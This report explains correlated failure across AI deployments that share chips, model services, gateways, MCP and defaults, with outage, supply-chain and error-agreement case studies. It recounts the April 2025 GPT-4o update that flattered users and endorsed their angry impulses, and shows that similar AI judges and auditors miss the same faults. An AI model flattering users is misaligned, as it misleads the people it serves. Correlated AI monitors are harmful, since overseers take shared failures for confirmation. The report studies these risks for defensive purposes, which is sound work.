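# Correlated failure across AI deployments that share base models, protocols and defaults

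## What is a correlated failure, and why does sharing a component cause one?

A correlated failure is a group of failures that occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. Engineers have studied the problem for decades because it determines how much protection a backup gives. Two pumps that break for unrelated reasons will seldom be out of action on the same day, but if they share a power cable, both will stop whenever it fails. The same problem now arises in AI because thousands of organisations run systems built from the same few parts. A bank's customer-service assistant and a recruiter's screening tool may have different owners and purposes but send their text to the same model at the same company.

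### The parts of an AI deployment

The biggest of these parts is usually a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the basis of many applications. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of such models. The model that another model or product is built from is its base model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between the company that provides the model, the company that provides a system built on it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. One firm can hold several of these roles, but a deployer usually did not help train the model it depends on.

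A growing share of deployments are agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, such as by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. Developers often build agents with an agent framework, a software library that handles planning and calls to outside tools. An agent needs a protocol to reach those tools, which is a shared set of rules for connecting AI systems to tools, data or each other. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard that lets data owners run MCP servers, to which any AI application that follows the standard can connect.

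The last kind of shared component is the default, a setting that applies unless the deployer changes it. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires human approval for an agent's actions by default, but customers can switch that off. This example comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and 20 supported MCP.

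### Four explanations for many failures at once

If forty firms report AI failures in one week, the obvious explanation is a common cause, meaning one fault or event that directly makes several systems fail. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen write that engineers have never settled on one definition, but that a common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic defect or event, and the coupling factor is the property that exposes several items to it, such as a shared design, software, maintenance staff or location.

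Sharing a component is a coupling factor. It does no damage by itself, but it lets a root cause that would have hurt one system hurt many. Suppose a model provider ships a faulty update, and forty firms have set their products to use the newest version automatically. The update is the root cause, and the firms' shared setting is the coupling factor. Engineers can reduce correlated failures by making faulty updates rarer or by making fewer systems depend on the same update.

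In a cascading failure, by contrast, one system fails first and causes others to fail. For example, a malfunctioning purchasing agent might flood a supplier's agent with orders until that agent breaks down too. The two firms must be connected, but they need not share a component. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, one of the older ones that Rausand and Lundteigen quote, explicitly excludes cascades. Economists make a similar distinction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contagion, in which distress spreads through financial links, from common exposure, in which one shock reaches many institutions at once. The distinction matters in practice because cutting the connections between firms can stop a cascade but does not fix a flaw they all already have.

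The two can follow one another, of course. A common cause may knock out ten systems, whose failures then bring down twenty more.

Some clusters of failures happen by chance. If 1,000 firms each have one bad day a year, at random, then between two and three fail on an average day. But on two or three days in the year, eight or more will fail. Anyone who looked only at those days would see a pattern. Evidence of correlation has to show more clustering than chance would produce.

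The remaining possibility is that the case was too hard. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. On 17 of the 330 problems, about 5%, every model gave a wrong answer. This could happen without any component breaking, and swapping one model for another in the pool would not have helped. Measuring how much of the agreement between models comes from hard cases and how much from shared components is a separate problem.

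### One hundred deployers

If 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01, or one a year. This is true however much the deployers have in common, because expected values add even when events depend on each other. Dependence changes how the failures are spread across years.

If the 100 deployers fail independently, about 37% of years have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and nearly all the rest have two, three or four. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 instead rely on one component and fail exactly when it does, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 fail in the remaining year.

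In the fully shared scenario, deployments look safer most of the time. There is a 90% chance that ten years pass without any failure, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if the deployers are independent. So a record without failures is poor evidence that a shared component is safe.

### Why the shared part does not average out

Real deployments lie somewhere between these extremes, and the usual measure of where is the correlation, r. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always move together. Suppose N systems each make an error with variance s² (the usual measure of spread), and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

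(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. The variance of the summed errors consists of N individual variances, each s², plus r·s² from each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging the errors divides this variance by N². The contribution of the individual variances therefore shrinks as N grows, while that of the pairs remains because their number grows about as fast as N².

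Each system's error can also be seen as the sum of a part specific to that system and a part shared by all of them. Averaging across systems cancels the specific parts, which point in different directions, but leaves the shared part unchanged because it is the same in every system.

The formula also applies to the 100 deployers. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the average is the share of deployers that fail in a year. The standard deviation of that share is about one percentage point if failures are independent and about ten under full sharing.

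*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) restates the result as an effective number of independent systems, N/(1 + (N − 1)r). With r at 0.1, a hundred systems spread risk about as well as nine independent ones. With r at 0.5, no number of systems spreads risk better than two independent ones would.

That second figure is close to one that Ross and colleagues measured. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each model's buying and selling that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of this residual was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models from the same pool could not bring it below 0.010, so diversifying could remove only about half of the variance. The setting was a stylised market, so these numbers should not be applied to hospitals or hiring, but the same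 arithmetic holds there.

The correlation r describes only pairs of systems, while the worst events involve all of them. Chen proves that for three or more systems, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all fail together. For example, suppose systems A and B each fail half the time, independently. If C fails exactly when A and B have the same result, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C fails exactly when A and B differ, the three never fail together. In both cases, C fails half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero.

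### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often use a blunter tool that deals with the joint event directly. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits a component's failure rate λ into two shares:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that affect only that component and common-cause failures, which in this model affect every component in the group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of the component's failures that are common-cause.

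Even when β is small, common causes can account for most of the risk. For example, a plant might have two pressure sensors, either of which can shut it down, each with a 2% chance of failing unnoticed between inspections. If they fail independently, the average chance that both have failed when needed is about 0.013%. With β at 5%, it is about 0.062%, and common causes account for four fifths of that. Adding a third sensor would reduce only the independent part.

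We can do the same for the 100 deployers by keeping each one's yearly risk at 1% but having a tenth of that risk come from a shared component.

| | Independent | β = 10% | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with none | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

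Moving a tenth of the risk into a shared part makes a mass failure some 13,000 times likelier, and hardly alters an ordinary year. (Splitting the deployers between two unrelated models would change the last column again, by making total failure much rarer and partial failure more frequent.)

For industrial sensors, a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 1% and 10%, though Rausand and Lundteigen call its scoring somewhat arbitrary. Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the model to AI agents that audit other AI agents. They use a β of 90% when the auditor is from the same model family as the agent it audits, and they state that this figure is an assumption.

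Ghanem and Al-Bander's version usefully gives each shared component its own chance of causing a joint failure. Suppose an agent and its auditors share a model that makes them all miss a fault 5% of the time and a tool layer that does so 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of these components causes a joint miss is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. Adding auditors that share both components cannot reduce the rate of missed faults below that. Removing a shared component can, though perhaps by less than the calculation implies, because it assumes that systems with nothing in common fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that such systems will still miss the same hard cases.

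The beta-factor model also exaggerates in one respect, since it assumes that every common-cause event makes all the systems sharing the component fail. A bad model update may not affect deployers who haven't installed it, and a flaw in image handling may not affect those who process only text. Later models, such as the binomial failure rate model of 1977, allow each exposed system's probability of failing in a shock to be less than one.

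### When failing together does more harm

If every failure costs $1 million regardless of what happens elsewhere, both of the extreme worlds above cost an average of $1 million a year. Correlated failures are therefore worse than scattered ones only if failing at the same time adds to the total cost.

Correlated failures can also create a queue for repairs. Suppose specialists can restore five deployers a day. A lone failure is over within a day, but when 100 deployers fail together, the last of them waits 20 days and the average wait is ten and a half. The 100 failures therefore cause about ten times as much lost service as they would if they happened separately. This matters less for software, because a provider that fixes a shared model may fix it for every customer at once. Deployers then queue only for work the provider cannot do centrally, such as finding and reversing the bad decisions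 each deployer's system made before the fix.

Sharing a component can also leave fewer substitutes when something fails. A deployer whose model fails can switch to a rival model, and its customers can go to a competitor, but only if those are still working. If one employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but that is little help if every employer screens with the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that withdrawing a widely used model would disrupt many businesses at once, even if the model had no fault.

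Correlation also raises the average loss when damage grows faster than the number of failures. A city can send patients elsewhere when one hospital's systems are down, but not when every hospital's are. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of failures, so that one failure causes 1 unit and ten cause 100. Independent deployers then cause about 2 units of damage a year on average. Fully shared ones cause 100, because a 1% chance of 100 failures is a 1% chance of 10,000 units. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. When none of these conditions holds, correlation makes the bad years worse and the good years better but doesn't change the long-run average.

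### Monoculture

A population exposed in this way is usually called a monoculture. In farming, the term means growing a single crop in a field, which is most dangerous when the plants are so genetically similar that one disease can attack them all, as happened in several crop epidemics. Writers on computer security borrowed the term for networks of machines running identical software, and AI researchers then adopted it from them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalizing "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021.

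A population can be a monoculture with respect to one weakness and not another. If a hundred deployers use five different models and one protocol, a flaw in one model affects only the deployers that use it, but a flaw in the protocol can affect them all. The deployers may not know which weaknesses they share. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the regulation of financial firms, observes that a firm cannot see a sector-wide dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls. Each of the 100 deployers in the table faces a 1% risk in every column, and could not tell from its own records which column it was in.

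## What do AI deployments share, and what happens when a shared part fails?

Deployers share hardware as well as software. The lowest layer of an AI deployment is a computing site, a building full of specialised chips. The site often belongs to a cloud company that rents out capacity. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses those chips to run a model service, which receives customers' text and returns the model's output. Frameworks, protocols and defaults sit on top of that service.

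How far a fault spreads depends on how many deployers share the faulty part, and there is less evidence about that number for parts higher in the stack. Researchers can estimate chip numbers from satellite images and company filings. They have little better than download counts for frameworks, and almost nothing for defaults.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, meaning parts whose loss stops everything that depends on them. It warned that if sectors such as finance and healthcare rely on a few models, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which they present as a choice of focus. That edition has no separate section on single points of failure, and its chapter on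 systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy. The change is therefore not evidence that the problem has shrunk.

### Computing sites and clouds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who buys AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. Its data cover five chip makers and miss some owners, so the percentages are approximate.

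The wider cloud market, which includes ordinary computing, is about as concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Synergy's shares for the last quarter of 2025, reported in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, were 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google, or 63% in total. Growth in their combined share probably doesn't explain the gap, since Amazon lost two points over the year to mid-2026 and Google gained two. The two totals may cover slightly different markets.

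Ownership is an imperfect guide to what fails together. Amazon has many data centres, and a power cut at one leaves the others running. But competing companies may rent chips in the same building, which a table of market shares wouldn't show.

Claude and Grok, which are rivals, have shared a site in Memphis, Tennessee, since the spring of 2026. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, runs two large sites there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the smaller one at about 276,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of it. The larger site has about 1.1 million, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists its users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Anthropic will pay nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A passage from SpaceX's stock-market filing, reproduced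 in Willison (2026), shows that the contracts cover capacity at both sites, and either party can leave with 90 days' notice.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users. The table combines the times and explanations in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

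| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no supplier named |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at the Memphis site, for an undisclosed reason |
| ChatGPT | About 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error, fixed at about 15:17; no cause given for further errors |

No company confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them, and Anthropic did not say whether its problem was related to Memphis. Other obvious possible sources of the trouble appeared to be working. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds had reported no major incident at the time, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, told ITPro that its services were operating normally. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident and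 its service history showed none.

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Reported uptime allows a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT and Claude would be down together by chance. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its Claude website. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts these figures to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If this downtime came in outages of two and a half hours each, three for ChatGPT and five for Claude, and the timing were random, each ChatGPT outage would have a 1.2% chance of overlapping a Claude outage. An overlap would then happen about once in seven years.

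Real outages are less random than that, because engineers tend to release changes during the working day, when customer load is also highest. If every outage fell within the busiest quarter of the week, ChatGPT and Claude outages would overlap by chance about once every two years. Their overlap on 3 September is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, particularly as OpenAI blamed its own routing error.

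The Claude and Grok outages, by contrast, began within about ten minutes of each other. On the same assumptions, the chance that a Claude outage would start that close to a given Grok outage is about 1 in 1,300, or 1 in 320 if outages happen only during busy hours. The two services also shared a known component, and that component failed. Most likely, the Memphis outage affected both of them and ChatGPT's fault was separate, but this is an inference.

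It is also possible that the failures cascaded, with people who could not use Claude or Grok turning to ChatGPT and overloading it. That would fit the later start of ChatGPT's problems, but nothing OpenAI said supports it.

If Memphis was the cause, the outage happened even though Anthropic had other suppliers. ITPro lists Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft among the companies whose infrastructure Anthropic uses. Having several suppliers protects a service from the loss of one only if the others have room for the extra work. AI companies rarely leave expensive chips idle, because spare capacity costs money every day and the outage it guards against may last only three hours.

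That morning, a firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup could have found both failing for at least half an hour, whether or not the faults were related. Gemini would probably have worked as a backup.

### Model services

Writers most often put concentration among model providers at 88%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives this as three companies' share of the enterprise market in late 2025, counting businesses that pay to connect their own software to a language model. It cites a 2025 report in which Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some caution, especially about which company comes first, but the general picture agrees with what Staufer and colleagues found when they catalogued agents and the models they run on.

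Combined shares hide how uneven a market is. A better guide to shared exposure is the chance that two dollars of spending, picked at random, went to the same company, which comes from squaring the shares and adding them up. For Menlo's three model companies it is about 28%, and for Synergy's three cloud companies about 14%. By this measure the model layer is twice as concentrated as the cloud beneath it. (Many deployers pay more than one provider, so it overstates how many would be helpless without one.)

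A model and the service that delivers it can fail separately. When Anthropic's own service broke down in early June 2026, customers who used the same Claude model through other companies' systems, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, were unaffected, according to an Anthropic statement in TechRound. A second route to the same model is enough for this kind of failure, and it is much easier to add than a second model, which may need different instructions and fresh testing.

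A second route to the same model doesn't help when the model itself changes. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of weekly users. The new version flattered people, praising bad ideas and endorsing users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

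By OpenAI's own account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway.

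No server went down, so a monitor that checks only whether a service responds would have detected no problem. The coupling factor was the automatic update. Developers whose products used a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o kept the old behaviour, even though they relied on the same model family and company. Staying on a fixed version is easy, but the protection is temporary because providers eventually retire old versions. It also delays improvements, including security fixes. Ordinary software involves the same trade-off. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed its users' computers.

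### When the law removes a supplier

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put pressure on Claude's users. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts what military suppliers may use in their work for the government.

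In August, a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

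Claude was still working normally, but for agencies that had built their systems on it, the order had much the same effect as a permanent outage, and it applied to all of them on the same day. Buying the model through Amazon or Google would not have helped, since the order covered the technology however it was bought, and neither would pinning an old version. An agency needed a model from another company that it had already tested, because many others would be trying to switch in the same weeks.

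The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. OpenAI used the same ability over its own models in April 2025, when it made a change that spread a fault to all users and then removed it.

### Frameworks and gateway libraries

Frameworks have no market-share figures comparable to those for chips or clouds, because most are free and nobody has to report using them. Download counts give some idea of scale, but automated systems often download a library again each time programmers test or rebuild a product, so one company can account for thousands of downloads.

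LiteLLM is an example of how much can depend on such a library. It is a gateway that lets a program call models from many providers through a single interface. Developers install it partly so they can switch providers when one is down. In March 2026, attackers uploaded tampered releases of LiteLLM to the public index of Python libraries. The added code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. The index blocked the releases within hours, but other companies' systems had already installed them automatically. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

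A gateway that spreads a deployer's risk across providers thus becomes a shared component. A deployer that relies on ChatGPT alone, at 99.64% uptime, loses about 32 hours a year. If it adds Claude as a backup and the two fail independently, their uptime figures imply that both would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes a year. A gateway that fails 0.1% of the time adds nearly nine hours. The deployer is still much better off than with ChatGPT alone, but almost all its remaining downtime comes from the gateway. If a faulty release causes that downtime, other users of the same gateway share it.

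Theft is worse than downtime in this respect, because adding model providers gives an attacker more keys to steal. A gateway typically holds the access keys for every provider it connects to, so an attacker who gets inside one can take them all.

### The Model Context Protocol

Staufer and colleagues have made the most careful count of MCP's reach so far, and found that most of the prominent agents they studied support it. Anthropic created the protocol in late 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and most of the major AI coding tools have adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

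An AI application can use MCP to reach a tool over a network or to start one as a program on the same computer. To start a local tool, Anthropic's official development kits (ready-made code that developers build on) run whatever command the application's settings contain. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that in many products an outsider could influence those settings and so run commands of their choosing on the computer.

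The kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all behaved this way. Their code was separate but followed one design, so a developer gained no protection from this weakness by picking one kit over another.

OX reported more than 150 million downloads of the affected software and estimated that up to 200,000 running copies were vulnerable. If both figures are right, there were at least 750 downloads for every vulnerable copy, so download counts are a poor measure of exposure. OX also counted just over 7,000 servers that anyone could reach from the internet. Copies that were not publicly reachable may still have been at risk, for example from a malicious add-on that an employee installed.

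OX's demonstrations were narrower. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and placed a test entry in 9 of the 11 public directories of MCP tools that they tried. These tests prove that the weakness existed in products with paying customers, but not how many of the 200,000 instances an attacker could have taken over. OX reported no attack by anyone else. It also sells tools that detect the problem, so it has a reason to present the largest numbers it can.

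Anthropic declined to change the design. It called the behaviour expected and said that developers were responsible for checking the input. OX replied, in effect, that thousands of developers would get this wrong and that one change to the official kits would protect them all. It proposed that the kits run only commands from an approved list, or only those that a tool has declared in advance.

A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article defended Anthropic better than the company's own brief statement did. The developer argued that the feature's whole purpose is to start a program, and that an attacker who supplies both the start-up command and the tool can hide the harmful code in the tool. By this reasoning, no restriction on the command would stop the attack, so the directories that distribute tools are responsible for keeping out malicious ones.

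This is convincing for malicious tools, but less so for most of the ten products in OX's table of findings. In those cases, the outsider's input came in through the product's own interface, and the user did not have to install a malicious tool. An approved list could block many of these attacks but not all, since one of the ten findings was a way around such a list. OX seems right that a safer default in the kits would have reduced the risk, but wrong to suggest that it would have protected millions of users instantly, because developers would still have had to install the new version.

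Without a central change, each project has to protect itself. OX made more than 30 private reports to individual projects, and its table marks only three of the ten products as patched, LiteLLM among them. All the repairs it documents are in individual products, not in the protocol's design. A new version of the MCP specification was due on 28 July 2026. Hayes (2026) predicted in *MCP Ships 40+ CVEs Into a Protocol About to Lock Them In* that the new version would make the start-up behaviour and a rule that leaves authentication optional permanent, because changing either later would break existing software. The article offers little evidence for this, and "permanent" is too strong, because MCP's maintainers had already replaced one of its methods of connection in 2025. But a change does become harder as more products depend on the old behaviour.

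The LiteLLM compromise differed from the MCP weakness in almost every way that affects the remedy. LiteLLM's maintainers had never intended the tampered code, so they could withdraw the bad release and deployers could return to a good one. Deployers who had stayed on an earlier version escaped. MCP's old versions had the same weakness as its new ones, and the party best placed to fix it did not think it was a fault. The LiteLLM compromise also led to confirmed theft during a window of hours, while the far larger numbers for MCP are for potential harm. Deployers could have avoided the LiteLLM compromise entirely by using a different gateway, but avoiding the MCP weakness would have required using a different protocol or adding the missing checks to MCP.

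### Defaults

The reach of a default is the number of deployers who use the component multiplied by the share who never change the setting. The number of deployers is uncertain for most AI components, and there is no good estimate of the share who keep the default. OX's ten products are examples of how a default spreads, since the developers of each one built on the standard start-up behaviour without adding enough protection.

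A company can create much the same exposure by requiring its engineers to use one tool. Amazon made its coding agent, Kiro, mandatory for most of its engineers, and in March 2026 its online shop suffered several failures within days of one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites reporting on internal documents that linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. Amazon had also cut many corporate jobs, which could have contributed. The cause is too unclear to count this case as a failure of a shared tool, but a tool that most engineers must use could put the same kind of mistake into many parts of a business.

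Changing a shared default can also fix a problem for everyone who uses it. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o for ChatGPT's users in about a day, and none of them had to do anything. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the setting and agreed that the new behaviour was wrong. Anthropic maintained the official MCP software development kits but regarded their behaviour as correct, so the work of fixing the problem fell to dozens of projects that had never chosen the design.

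## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Replacing a failing model with a rival company's model does not help a deployer if both models make the same mistake. Models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. It is harder to tell how much of this overlap comes from the models themselves, because some test questions are hard for any model and others have the wrong answer in the answer key.

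### Measuring agreement on errors

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can see which wrong option a model picked. The simplest measure is how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. If both chose at random among the wrong options, they would match a third of the time on four-option questions and a ninth of the time on ten-option questions.

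This measure leaves out how often the two models fail on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one that includes it, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement is the share that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement, and it cannot exceed 1.

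For example, suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 640 questions and both wrong on 40, and they would pick the same wrong option on about 13 of those 40. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3%. The table shows two pairs of models with these accuracies.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 640 |
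| Both wrong, same answer | 60 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 | 16 |
| Only one right | 200 | 320 |
| Agreement when both err | 60% | 60% |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.03 |

For pair A, observed agreement is 76%, so CAPA is (0.760 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.31. When both models err, they agree equally often in both pairs, but the models in pair A err together two and a half times as often. If a firm used one model to check the other and accepted any answer on which they agreed, 60 of the first model's 200 errors would get through with pair A, compared with 24 with pair B.

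The full version of CAPA uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its top choice. A model that gives two options 51% and 49% is very close to one that gives them 49% and 51%, even though their top answers differ.

### What the large comparisons found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study and covers more than 350 models. It uses 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

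Kim and colleagues found that when two models both erred on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. The strangest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3. Both models got the same 22% or so of questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

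They then estimated what makes two models more likely to agree when both err. Sharing a developer added 2 percentage points to agreement on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 on Hugging Face, the only dataset where they could test it. On Helm, agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, about six times the effect of a shared developer. Accurate models, which deployers are most likely to buy, are therefore also the most likely to share errors.

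Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that models built from one another would not distort the result. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests.

Recent models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Shared errors partly explain this, but a vote also loses accuracy when weaker models outnumber a stronger one.

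Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

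Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. A judge model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge and deflates those of stronger models, whose correct answers the judge marks wrong when its own answer is mistaken. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when firms have AI agents check each other's work, a shared failure looks exactly like successful confirmation.

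### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models might fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each miss 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones, and a test of 1,000 questions contains equal numbers of both. Each model scores 80%, as in the table above, but they both fail on about 62 questions, rather than the 40 expected from their overall scores alone.

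A wrong answer key has an even stronger effect, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Chen's original paper, from June 2026, shows how misleading this can be. All 67 models seemed to fail the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%. Chen interpreted the gap as a sign of a common weakness that pairwise figures cannot detect.

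In September, Chen published a correction, *CO · FAILURE* (2026). An audit had traced all 17 cases to the evaluation. Sixteen were grading defects, and one was an answer cut short. In some cases, the answer key contained text such as "x=5" or a unit of measurement, and the grader could not match any model's response to it. The corrected count is 0 of 330.

Other parts of the original result have changed too. Chen had reported that all the models failed the same 10 of 79 hard science questions once the answer options were removed, but most of those 10 could not be answered without the options. Of 54 questions that could be, none was failed by every model, although four were under the strictest way of combining the five AI judges' verdicts. Chen's proof about the limits of pairwise correlations still holds.

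Finding no joint failures in 330 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The definition of joint failure is also very strict, because all 67 models must fail on the same question. Most deployers choose among models from three or four companies, and those models could all fail on a question that some obscure model gets right.

Faulty questions are common enough to affect how models rank. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* puts the error rate in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, at up to 5%. After researchers revised the questions, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, describes a simple way to find such errors by rechecking every question that at most one model answered correctly. This revealed two errors in one exam's answer key, though some of the other flagged questions were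 just difficult.

Errors in the answer keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and models otherwise err independently. Two models that each miss 40% of questions will then give the same answer on about 35% of the questions both are marked wrong on, close to the one third expected by chance. For two models that each miss 10%, the share is about 68%. Better models make fewer real errors, so the faulty questions, on which both usually give the true answer, make up more of the questions both are marked wrong on. Only an audit of the keys could show how much of the trend on the two leaderboards comes from wrong keys.

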